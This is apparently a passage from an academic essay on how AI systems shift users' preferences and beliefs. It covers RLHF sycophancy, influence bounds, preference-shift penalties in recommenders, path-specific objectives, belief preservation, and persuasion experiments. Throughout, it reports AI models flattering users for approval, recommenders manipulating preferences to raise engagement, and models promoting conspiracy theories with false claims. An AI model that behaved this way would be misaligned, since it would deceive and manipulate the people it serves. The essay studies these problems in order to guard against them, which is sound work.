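This objection applies in practice to how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare the model's responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Carroll and colleagues regard the standard version as similar to final reward, because the rater judges a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. The model may therefore learn to win approval by flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving things out. The comparison with initial reward applies when developers use a reward function learned at the start to score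 long interactions.

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) treat sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users who need correcting, as the strongest evidence that approval is a poor target. They argue that people reward agreement more reliably than correction, especially when the correction threatens their identity or status. Paying dedicated raters does not solve the problem, because raters judge legal answers or code beyond their expertise by fluency, confidence and length.

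The cited experiments on sycophancy date from 2023 and 2024, so they do not measure current models, and Kazeev and Phan say that developers themselves treat sycophancy as a defect. Sycophancy is also incomplete evidence for the self-validation objection, because a model that agrees with what a user already thinks wins approval without changing what the user wants. It shows that this kind of training can reward approval however the model obtains it, but not whether models also obtain it by changing people's preferences.

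### Asking the earlier self as well

One reply to the objection is to require the person's approval both before and after the change. Bob refuses beforehand and Derek objects afterwards, so both changes fail. This requirement is less strict than ParetoUD because only selves who actually exist have a veto. A pupil whom the tutoring system could have humiliated but didn't can no longer veto good teaching. The personal trainer still fails because the tired user doesn't want to be nudged.

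People may not be the best judges of a change in their preferences before it happens. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches someone what they could not have known without having it and also changes what they care about. Becoming a parent is one of her examples. Beforehand, a person cannot know what parenthood will be like for them, and it may change the standards by which they would judge it. If they refuse to endorse such a change in advance, that may show only that they cannot imagine the alternative.

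This argument weakens the earlier self's approval as much as its refusal, since Derek was equally unable to foresee life as a poet. It also covers fewer cases than it seems to. The tired user has probably exercised before and knows what it is like. Bob can learn a lot about conspiracy theorists by watching them, and many people would trust his refusal for that reason.

If neither self is a reliable judge, one could weigh their verdicts, as Richard Pettigrew proposes, instead of giving each a veto. Let $w$ be the weight of the later self and $1 - w$ the weight of the earlier one. Showing Bob the content once is then worth

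$$-100(1 - w) + 100w = 200w - 100,$$

while doing nothing is worth 10. Converting him becomes the better choice when $w$ exceeds 0.55. The trainer's case has the same numbers, so any single value of $w$ either permits both changes or forbids both. The designer could use different weights in the two cases, but would need a reason to trust one later self more than the other, and endorsement was supposed to provide that reason.

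(Consent given beforehand is a different condition, since a person can agree to a process without knowing whether they will like the outcome.)

### Telling the person how the change came about

Another reply is to count approval only if it survives learning how the change was made. John Christman's 1991 account of autonomy includes a test of this sort. Under it, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they done so. The test also requires that nothing was impairing their capacity to reflect at the time.

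The test works well against influence that depends on secrecy. Alice is content with her eating habits, but she might feel differently if she learned that her assistant soothed her because contented users give higher scores. Since people often don't notice that a conversation has influenced them, she would need a record of what happened as well as her own memory.

Bob is a harder case because, in the model, he already approves of the action that changed him. The +100 in the table is his score for the system showing him the content, so telling him about it may make no difference. Christman's proviso might exclude his approval if the content has damaged his ability to weigh evidence, but then the damage would make the influence illegitimate, whether or not Bob approves. The explanation is also another influence on the person. If Alice's assistant explains how it soothed her, that explanation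 can also soothe her concerns about the influence.

### Looking at the history of the change

Mele's own answer to the case of Beth is that her history matters, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to assess and revise her values, whereas Ann used that capacity to develop her own. On this view, a change that bypasses the capacity is illegitimate even if the person later endorses it completely. This is the most direct reply to the self-validation objection, because a system that changed someone's values this way cannot make the change legitimate by producing more approval afterwards.

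The DR-MDP can also express such a requirement. No reward function $R_\theta$ can directly score a change in the person's condition, but an objective $U(\xi)$ can, because $\xi$ records every action and every condition the person passes through. Carroll and colleagues prove that any such objective can be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process if the state includes the whole history. A designer could therefore give the lowest possible score to any $\xi$ in which a forbidden method changed the person.

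It is hard to decide which methods to forbid. Bonicalzi and colleagues say that accounts which judge autonomy partly by its causal history have a persistent problem separating the causes that defeat autonomy from the ordinary causes of behaviour without being arbitrary. They also point to research in cognitive science which suggests that surroundings and automatic processes shape even choices that people consider rational and their own. A ban on everything that bypasses reflection would therefore rule out much of ordinary life, including the way parents instil values in children too young to assess them. Brainwashing should clearly be forbidden, but it is less clear whether the ban should cover a soothing tone or the order in which a feed shows true reports.

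Bonicalzi and colleagues do not settle the dispute about autonomy. They draw several elements of autonomy from the rival accounts: acting on motives one recognises as one's own, responding to reasons, and being able to step back from a motive and reject it. They credit Christman and Mele with already combining endorsement and critical thinking. That combination would distinguish Bob from the trainer's user if the conspiracy content left Bob less able to change his mind and the exercise did not have the same effect on the user. One could investigate whether this is true, but we can't tell from the numbers in the two examples.

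### Reflection guided by a language model

Any of these conditions would be easier to apply if there were a reliable way to get people to reflect. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system in which a language model guides the reflection. A participant comments on a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour, such as whether it was respectful. The language model suggests which features the participant seems to be relying on and proposes others to consider. After replying, the participant can revisit the examples if their view has changed.

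The system then asks about the case it is least sure of, where its probabilities for "respectful" and "disrespectful" are closest. Finally, a language model takes the whole conversation as input and judges new cases on the participant's behalf.

In the first study, 21 participants judged whether an agent gathering apples among other agents' orchards behaved respectfully. In the second, nine participants chose what a self-driving car should do when every option could harm someone. After the dialogue, which took 16 to 18 minutes on average, each participant labelled 50 scenarios. Blair and colleagues compared some of these labels with the predictions of the system and of a version without the reflective dialogue.

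| Method | Respectful behaviour (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |

The first column gives balanced accuracy, which corrects for one answer being more common than the other. The dialogue improved accuracy in both studies, though the second study was very small and its result was borderline ($p = 0.05$). The system needed four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. With 30 labels, the neural network did clearly better on the car dilemmas. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so a newer model might perform differently.

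The interviews matter more for the self-validation objection. Several participants in the first study revised or widened their idea of respect in response to the language model's suggestions, although at least one did not. Blair and colleagues take this as evidence that reflective dialogue is valuable, and it may be. But the participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so their labels may partly reflect ideas the model gave them. We therefore can't infer from the higher accuracy how far the system helped people express their views and how far it made those views easier to predict.

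### Aspirations in place of present preferences

Kazeev and Phan think that developers should stop using people's reactions as the main target. They argue that when people reflect on what kind of AI they would like to deal with, they want it to be accurate rather than flattering, even though their ratings reward flattery. They therefore propose a fixed minimum standard, which they call a floor. The system should aim to solve the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, it should adapt to people's differing values, such as whether they put the individual or the group first.

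Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a constraint that rules out lying, however good the result. They do so because a system that aims at good outcomes may discover that exaggerating a treatment's benefits makes patients more likely to follow it. Requiring the later self's approval would not rule out this lie, because the patients may well be grateful.

They respond to the worry that users will leave an assistant that doesn't flatter them by arguing that the harms of flattery may eventually change what the market rewards. They concede, however, that an assistant that lectures a user who asks for a sales pitch will lose that user. They answer the objection that aggregated preferences are more democratic by arguing that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that in practice "aggregate preference" means the preferences of whichever raters the developer paid.

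Another objection is that the floor reflects one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence of it comes from a particular tradition, but argue that each part can be judged by something other than popular approval. Accuracy, for example, is judged against the facts, and honesty against the model's own estimates of what is true. They prefer the floor to coherent extrapolated volition for a similar reason. An idealised humanity might approve of well-meant deception, and a system that followed its wishes would then deceive people.

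Appealing to benchmarks makes the floor harder for a system to manipulate, but the floor then no longer depends on anyone's reflective approval. It still separates Bob from the trainer's user, assuming the conspiracy content is false and the trainer can encourage people honestly. It gives less guidance when an honest system moves someone between two acceptable values, such as ambition and family life. Kazeev and Phan would judge the system's competence by the user's own goal, but a system that can change that goal can also change the standard it is judged by.

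## Influence bounds

An influence bound limits how far, or how fast, a system may move a person's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline. The bound does not depend on anyone's approval, so the system can't satisfy it by changing the standards that the person judges by. Kanwal and Tran include such a bound among their five constraints. One case they consider is a recommender that aims at immediate enjoyment and shows more and more short, fast content, which may gradually shorten its users' attention spans.

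### A cap and a budget

The bound compares the policy under examination, $\pi$, with a baseline policy, $\pi_0$. At each step $t$, the designer takes the average preference state that each policy would produce and measures the distance between the two:

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

A policy is admissible only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \leq B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \leq \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for every } t.$$

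The cap $\delta_{\max}$ limits the distance at each step, and the budget $B$ limits the sum of the distances over the period. The measure $d$ depends on how the designer represents preferences. For a list of numbers, it can be Euclidean distance, and for probabilities of choosing each option, it can be the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If nobody can observe the preferences directly, the designer can compare what people would choose in a fixed situation.

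Kanwal and Tran give no numerical examples, but some invented figures show how the sum behaves. Suppose a scale from 0 to 1 measures a user's taste for short videos, and the budget is 2. A lasting shift of 0.05 uses up the budget in 40 steps. A shift of 0.5 that disappears after three steps adds 1.5 to the sum, so it is admissible if the cap is at least 0.5. Over time, the sum penalises a small lasting change more than a large temporary one.

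This makes sense for a shortened attention span, which does more harm the longer it lasts, but less so for teaching, because a pupil who comes to like algebra slightly more uses up the budget just by continuing to like it. A fixed budget also becomes stricter over longer periods. Over 1,000 steps, a budget of 2 allows an average distance of only 0.002.

A designer could instead add up the changes from one step to the next. The lasting shift would then total 0.05, and the temporary one would total 1 (0.5 out and 0.5 back), which reverses the ranking. Kanwal and Tran's sum reflects how long people live with altered preferences, while the alternative reflects how much the system moves those preferences in total.

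The cap is described as a limit on the speed of change, but it doesn't quite work as one because it compares the person with the baseline at the same step, not with the person one step earlier. Under a cap of 0.5, a system may move someone 0.5 away from the baseline in a single step, but may not move them 0.6 away over several years. A speed limit would restrict how much that distance can grow from one step to the next.

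### What averages hide

The formula takes averages before it measures the distance, so opposite changes cancel. Suppose all users start at 0 on a political scale and would stay there without the system. If the system pushes half of them to +0.3 and the other half to −0.3, the average is still 0 and the formula gives an influence of zero, although the system has split the population in two. Changing $d$ does not fix this, because the changes cancel before $d$ is applied.

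An average can also hide a large change in a few people. If 0 stands for Bob's natural condition and 1 for the conspiracy theorist, a cap of 0.05 on the average shift would permit the system to move everyone slightly or to convert one person in twenty completely.

Comparing the whole distribution of preferences at each step would detect the split population, but it would miss a system that turned some left-wing users right-wing and equally many right-wing users left-wing, since the totals would not change. The definition of influence that Carroll and colleagues use can detect this as well, because it compares the whole sequence of conditions that people pass through. Another remedy is to measure each user's distance from their own baseline before averaging. This is easy in a simulation, but in real life each person either uses the system or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes.

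Kanwal and Tran say that large or rapid shifts are a particular concern when they leave the person worse off, but the formula has no term for this. The preferences of the personal trainer's user shift exactly as far as Bob's, so any cap and budget that permit the trainer also permit the conspiracy feed.

### Allowing no influence

The strictest possible bound is zero. Carroll and colleagues call this version constrained real-time reward. The system maximises real-time reward, but only among policies that leave the distribution of the person's conditions exactly as it would be under inaction:

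$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{\text{RT}}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

The constraint forbids moving the person into a different condition, and in all four cases every action except inaction does that. The system can therefore only do nothing in the cases of Bob, Derek and the trainer's user. In the clickbait example it serves ordinary news, which counts as inaction there.

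The system can act only when it can be useful without affecting how the person evaluates things. An assistant that books train tickets may have many ways to do this, while a news feed has hardly any. Because $\theta$ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, even telling a user that a train is late could count as influence if it changed how they rated the assistant's next suggestion. The equality must also hold exactly, so a policy that raised a reader's chance of taking up gardening by one in a million would violate it. A budget above zero, like Kanwal and Tran's, relaxes this requirement.

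Another of the eight objectives, natural shifts reward, permits influence but tries to give the system no credit for it. It scores each step by the preferences that the person would have had at that step without the system:

$$U_{\text{NS}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

This avoids the lock-in that initial reward causes. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the best policy is to show him the content once, because he wants it at that moment, and then stop. He would have recovered by the second step if left alone, so his natural preferences determine the score from then on.

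Derek gets no such protection. Without the assistant he would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so the objective scores his life by that ambition, and the best policy is still to push him into poetry and keep him there. The clickbait reader does even worse than under real-time reward with a long horizon. A reader who had never seen clickbait would trust the site and prefer the clickbait headline at every step. The objective uses this hypothetical reader's scores even as the real reader becomes disillusioned, so the best policy is to serve clickbait throughout.

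Carroll and colleagues add that both approaches treat the natural course of a person's preferences as the standard, so both give up the chance of a system that helps people develop further than they would have on their own.

### A recommender that penalises shifts

Some of the same researchers had tried a softer version on a simulated recommender. A 2021 conference abstract, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems*, outlined the idea, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues published the full study in 2022 as *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They wanted designers to forecast how a new recommender would change its users before deploying it, and to train it to avoid changes that looked suspicious.

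Preferences are difficult to forecast because a service records what people choose but not what they prefer. The researchers therefore assumed that a user with preferences $u$ is more likely to choose an item $x$ the higher its value $u^T x$. They then trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen. The network estimates a user's next preferences from their history, and the assumed rule turns this estimate into a prediction of their next choice. Training compares the prediction with the actual choice, so the network learns how preferences change without anyone observing them.

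To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the designer lets it offer items to a simulated user. The network and the rule produce the user's choice, the designer adds that choice to the user's history, and the process repeats. The designer runs this simulation many times to estimate where users' preferences would end up.

Rather than trying to define a bad shift, the researchers named two "safe shifts" that they were fairly willing to trust and treated any large departure from these as a warning. The first was no change from the user's initial preferences, and the second was the change that would occur if the user saw randomly selected items. Ideally, they would have used the preferences of someone who could look through all the content unaided, but no data on such people exist.

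Their measure of distance was indirect. It takes the items that the user actually chose and asks how much less engaging they would have been under the safe preferences:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t)^T u_t - (x_t)^T u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

The training objective added together engagement with these items under the user's actual preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with a random feed. It therefore penalized preference shifts but did not bound them in Kanwal and Tran's sense, because enough extra engagement could offset any shift.

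In the simulation, preferences were directions on a circle. All users started near 130°. The researchers made users' choices less random when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could earn more by moving them there. Users also tended to adopt preferences that suited what they expected the recommender to offer. The network learned from 7,500 interaction records of ten steps each.

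The main comparison used the simulator's true rules for how users change, so errors in the network did not affect it. The columns give the average total engagement of 1,000 simulated users, measured by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
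| Plans far ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans far ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender drove almost all users to the same small region of the circle. They engaged most with what it offered them, but their original selves would have got nothing from it. The short-sighted recommender had a similar but weaker effect. With the penalty, the far-sighted recommender kept users much closer to both safe shifts.

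Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but the drop from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which few companies would consider small. The last column is weaker evidence than it seems, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise that quantity. The simulated users' preferences visibly stayed closer to their starting point, which is better evidence.

A real designer would have to rely on the network's estimates. When the researchers trained the recommenders on simulated users from the network, the penalised one still scored higher, with an estimated sum of 15.15 against 7.17. But the network overestimated the unpenalised recommender, whose true sum was only 3.36. It also estimated that recommender's engagement by random-feed preferences at +1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. These estimates are good enough to choose between the two recommenders, but they would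 be less useful for enforcing a fixed limit like $B$, because the error made the more manipulative recommender look safer than it was.

The researchers stress that real people change in more complicated ways, for example when their beliefs about the world change, and that they deliberately built a setting that rewarded manipulation. The study therefore shows that a penalty can work when there is an incentive to manipulate and someone has modelled the users well, but it does not measure how strong that incentive is on an actual service.

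### Removing the incentive but not the effect

A penalty discourages influence by lowering the system's reward for it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead try to make influence useless to the system. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and deliberate interference with it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples.

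A recommender's action can affect its reward in several ways. It can please the user directly, or it can change the user's preferences so that later recommendations do better. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that do not pass through the delicate part. To evaluate an action $a$, the system calculates

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}.$$

This is the total reward the system would get by taking $a$ and then following its policy $\pi$, if the user's preferences $Z$ developed as they would have after some default action $\bar a$. Since $a$ does not affect the preferences in this calculation, the system gains nothing by changing them.

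Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. A robot with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as though the person will stay where they are, so pushing has no value and the robot takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, including a random error by the robot, the robot takes the short path. A recommender built this way would not try to make users predictable, but it would take advantage of any who became predictable.

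They also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. They compared three ways of filling in the users' pretended preferences: simulating a trusted default policy, assuming a simple rule for how tastes drift, and freezing the preferences. All three slowed the drift without noticeably reducing accuracy, and the default policy did slightly better than the other two.

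None of them stopped the drift. A recommender that predicts well shows people more of what they like, and in this simulation that made them like it even more. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand pressure from many directions, but they say that stability is hard to prove. They also describe a possible failure, in which the content a user finds most interesting happens to radicalise them, and a system designed only to interest the user shows it anyway.

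"Incentive" has a narrower meaning here than in the DR-MDP. For Farquhar and colleagues, a system has an incentive to control a person's preferences only if doing so is a means to its reward. In the DR-MDP, it has one if every optimal policy changes them. Under initial reward, Derek's assistant has an incentive only in the broader sense, because it changes his preferences by making him a poet but gets no reward for changing them.

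Over more than one step, experiments alone generally cannot identify the effects the method counts, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. Someone also has to draw the causal diagram, at least partly measure the relevant mental states, and decide which are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues describe this last decision as a complicated ethical choice.

### Choosing the baseline

All these methods need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. Suppose a pupil's liking for algebra would not change without tutoring, and a good human tutor would raise it by 0.20. One tutoring program raises it by 0.25, and a dull one has no effect. The first program is further from the baseline than the second if the baseline is no tutoring, but closer if it is the human tutor.

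| Program | Distance from no tutoring | Distance from a human tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Effective program | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Dull program | 0 | 0.20 |

With a cap of 0.1, only the dull program passes if the baseline is no tutoring, and only the effective one passes if the baseline is the human tutor. A school would probably want the second result. But a tutor baseline requires the program to have about the same influence as the tutor, including any bad habits or prejudices the tutor passes on. Somebody must also choose the tutor, and Kanwal and Tran accept that the right comparison varies with culture and a person's stage of development.

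"No system" is hard to define for a feed, although it looks more neutral, because a user without the feed might read a newspaper, talk to friends or open a rival app, and each would influence them differently. The random recommender in the 2022 study is well defined, but it also moved the simulated users, towards the opposite side of the circle from where the trained recommenders moved them. A random feed's effect on people depends on its catalogue, so if most of the catalogue is conspiracy content, the "natural" change will be towards conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers should be all the more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

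The easiest baseline for a company to use is the previous version of its system, because it can give the old version to some users and the new version to others. But small changes add up. If each version moves people by 0.05 in the same direction relative to the previous one, every update stays under a cap of 0.1, but after twenty updates people are a full point from where the first version left them. These comparisons also leave out the first version's own effect. Keeping one old version running for a small group of users would reveal the accumulated change, though only relative to that version.

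A path-specific objective resets its baseline to the person's current preferences at every decision, because a system should respond to people as they are. If a bound on influence reset its baseline in the same way, it would not count any past influence.

### Preferences formed by addiction or discrimination

A baseline that excludes the AI system still includes other influences on people's preferences. A smoker's desire for cigarettes may come from nicotine and years of advertising. A woman may not want to apply for promotion because her employers have always passed over women who applied. Philosophers call the second kind of preference adaptive, meaning that people have adjusted what they want to what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are not worth having.

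An influence bound protects these preferences as firmly as any others. If the smoker would have gone on wanting cigarettes, an assistant that helps her stop wanting them moves her far from the baseline, while one that sells her cigarettes does not move her at all. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline suits limiting manipulation but not cases where a person's existing course reflects addiction, discrimination or violence, and that respecting the person's agency may then require intervention. They point out that public health campaigns already try to change what smokers want, and that feminist and critical race scholars have long refused to take preferences formed under inequality at face value.

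The baseline could instead be what the person would have wanted without the addiction or the discrimination. This is fairly clear for nicotine, since many people have never smoked. It is much harder to say what a woman would have wanted in a society that had never discriminated against women, because nearly everything else about her life would have been different too. The baseline then becomes an idealised self, and the designer again has to find out what that self wants.

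Another reply is to exempt harmful preferences from the bound. But then somebody has to decide which preferences are harmful, and the main attraction of a bound was that it made this decision unnecessary. A company that wanted to convert Bob could say that his trust in official sources was the product of propaganda. Requiring the person to ask for the change would guard against this and help a smoker who wants to quit, but it would do little for someone who has adapted so thoroughly that she does not think of asking.

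The objection is strongest against a cap and budget that apply equally to every preference. A designer can allow more movement where good independent evidence shows harm, as with smoking, and less in politics or religion. The bound then depends on judgements about particular preferences, though fewer and more limited ones than a complete theory of what people ought to want would require.

### Keeping options open

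Kanwal and Tran's empowerment constraint limits the loss of a person's future options rather than how far their preferences move, and it is strictest when the system is least certain what the person wants. They give no formula or tolerance, but they refer to a standard measure of empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action reliably leads to its own outcome, someone who can bring about any of eight outcomes has at most three bits of empowerment. Someone limited to two outcomes has one bit, and someone whose actions make no difference has none.

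Distance and empowerment can give opposite results. An assistant that persuades Taylor to become a teacher changes Taylor's preferences a lot, but it may leave most of Taylor's options open if Taylor can retrain later. A feed that makes people slightly less interested in other sources of news barely changes their preferences, but if they then cancel their subscriptions and lose touch with the friends who used to argue with them, they have far fewer ways of changing their minds.

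An empowerment constraint also handles the cases of the smoker and the woman who does not apply for promotion better than a strict bound on distance, which would forbid an assistant from helping them. Breaking an addiction makes it easier to act on other desires, and learning that promotion is possible adds an option without obliging anyone to take it, so an assistant could help with both and still satisfy the empowerment constraint.

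Counting outward options is not enough. The converted Bob can still press every button he could press before, including the one that would turn the system off, but he no longer wants to turn it off. Kanwal and Tran therefore say that the measure has to cover what people can still come to believe and want. They do not say how to count possible wants, and anyone counting them has to decide whether eight brands of cereal are worth more than two careers. People also have good reasons to give up options. Marriage, parenthood and religious vows narrow a person's future, and an adviser who always favoured keeping options open would steer people away from them.

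The constraint weakens as the system grows more confident about what the person wants. This is reasonable if the confidence comes from knowing the person better, but a system can also become more confident by making the person more predictable. The unpenalised recommender made its simulated users more predictable by shifting their preferences. A designer who adopts the constraint would therefore need a measure of uncertainty that the system cannot lower by changing the person.

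## Belief preservation

Belief preservation is a way to judge a change in preferences by what happens to the beliefs behind it, whether or not the person approves. Suppose Alice goes back to eating burgers because of what her assistant told her about her blood pressure. Most people would object if the assistant misled her by saying that high readings are harmless, but not if she learned from it that her reading was normal.

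### Strict and weak forms

Under the strict form of belief preservation, a system must not change the beliefs behind a person's preferences. Under the weak form, it may change those beliefs as long as it doesn't make them less accurate.

The strict form has the advantage that nobody has to decide what is true. An examiner only has to compare Alice's beliefs before and after. But it would stop the assistant from telling her about the normal reading, and a tutor from teaching anything that affects what a pupil wants. An assistant that answers questions could hardly operate under it.

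Kanwal and Tran adopt the weak form and call it epistemic integrity. In earlier research, they found that students' educational preferences can rest on inaccurate folk theories, and that correcting the theories changes the preferences. They ask that a system at least not worsen such factual errors, and they allow it to reduce them where reliable evidence exists.

Let $\mathcal{B}_{\text{up}}$ be the set of beliefs that influence a person's preferences, and let $e_j(t)$ be the error of belief $j$ at step $t$, by a suitable standard of evidence. The constraint rules out any policy that does not satisfy

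$$\mathbb{E}[e_j(t+1)] \leq e_j(t) \quad \text{for every belief } j \text{ in } \mathcal{B}_{\text{up}}.$$

The inequality applies to each belief separately, so an assistant can't make up for misleading Alice about her blood pressure by correcting her about salt.

How to measure the error depends on the kind of belief. For forecasts, Kanwal and Tran suggest scores such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gives a claim and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). If Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that her blood pressure is too high, and it is, her error is $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$. An assistant that reassures her until her estimate falls to 30% raises the error to 0.49 and fails the condition. For a belief spread over several possibilities, the designer can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the related Kullback–Leibler divergence. Where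 beliefs form part of a larger model of how something works, only uncertainty that more information could reduce should count as error, so someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads is making no mistake.

The inequality uses an expected value because honest evidence sometimes misleads. Suppose Alice starts at 50%, with an error of 0.25, and takes a test that is right 80% of the time. If she trusts it to that degree, she ends up at 80% or 20%, and her expected error is 0.16. The test is admissible even though it moves her away from the truth one time in five. The same averaging can also permit an occasional lie. If a system brings her to 90% confidence in the truth when it is honest, and down to 10% the one time in twenty that it lies, her expected error is only 0.05. A designer who wants to forbid lying needs a separate rule, such as the honesty requirement in Kazeev and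 Phan's floor.

The inequality also compares Alice's error with her error one step earlier, not with a baseline. If the assistant keeps her occupied at home when she would otherwise have gone to her doctor and learned the truth, her error does not rise and the assistant passes. If her blood pressure goes up while she still thinks it is normal, her error rises even though the assistant did nothing. Comparing her beliefs with those she would have held without the system would fix both problems, but the designer would again have to choose a baseline.

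### Beliefs as a separate variable

The DR-MDP can't express this condition as it stands, because $\theta$ combines beliefs, emotions and preferences. When Bob's $\theta$ changes, the change looks the same in the model whether the feed gave him false beliefs or a new taste. Carroll and colleagues accept that it seems strange to treat a change of mind as a change in reward function if only the person's beliefs about the world have changed. They think it is important to model beliefs separately, but very hard to disentangle everything else from preferences.

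In Kanwal and Tran's model, the world $x$, the preferences $\theta$ and the beliefs $b$ are separate variables that change together. With a prime marking the value at the next step, the model gives the probabilities

$$P(x', \theta', b' \mid x, \theta, b, a, m).$$

Here $a$ is the system's action and $m$ is the way it presents information, frames options and asks for input, which the designers control.

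Considering beliefs separately gives a reason to treat Bob and the personal trainer's user differently, which the payoffs did not. If the conspiracy content is false, the feed makes Bob's beliefs less accurate and fails the condition. The trainer can pass by encouraging its user honestly. However, the condition doesn't protect people from everything they may regret, since an assistant that pushed Derek into poetry without deceiving him would pass.

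A designer who models beliefs separately still has to choose an objective. Carroll and colleagues mention scoring everything as the person would if their beliefs were correct, so that the system can't earn a higher score just by misleading them. The system could still raise its score with some lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's benefits to a patient who would want it if they knew the facts. Such lies violate epistemic integrity because they make the patient's beliefs less accurate.

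Since people's choices rarely reveal which variable has changed, somebody also has to ask them what they believe.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments in *Science* in which short conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the reduction persisted at a two-month follow-up. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found a reduction even when participants thought the AI was a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found one for conspiracy theories about health.

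The method also works, though less strongly, when there is little evidence to cite. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran experiments within days of the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life (472 participants) and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk (1,042). Participants who suspected a conspiracy read a list of known facts, talked to a model about an unrelated topic, or discussed the conspiracy with a model that tried to change their minds. On a scale from 0 to 100, the debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the unrelated conversation, and by about 6 compared with the list. Evidence of a lasting effect on how people judged later events was mixed.

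The strict form would forbid all these conversations, and the weak form would permit them. But a method that corrects beliefs might also make them less accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. Three of the four experiments used versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

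| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for | Change in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the model promoted theories about as effectively as it debunked them. Participants also rated the model as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger when it was promoting a theory, so their approval would have been a poor guide to whether it had misled them. When a second conversation corrected the false claims immediately afterwards, belief in the theories fell below its starting level.

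Telling the model to be accurate removed about two-thirds of the promoting effect and left the debunking effect roughly the same. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed and often argued against it. In the fourth experiment, which gave newer models permission to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote and lowered belief by 14 points. So developers can build something like the weak form into a model, but at least three leading models at the time did not have it.

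### Political persuasion and accuracy

Experiments on political persuasion come closer to measuring preferences, because they measure support for policies. The largest is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, who had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation. The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

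The researchers gave the models different strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than this basic instruction. Strategies that produced more factual claims tended to persuade more.

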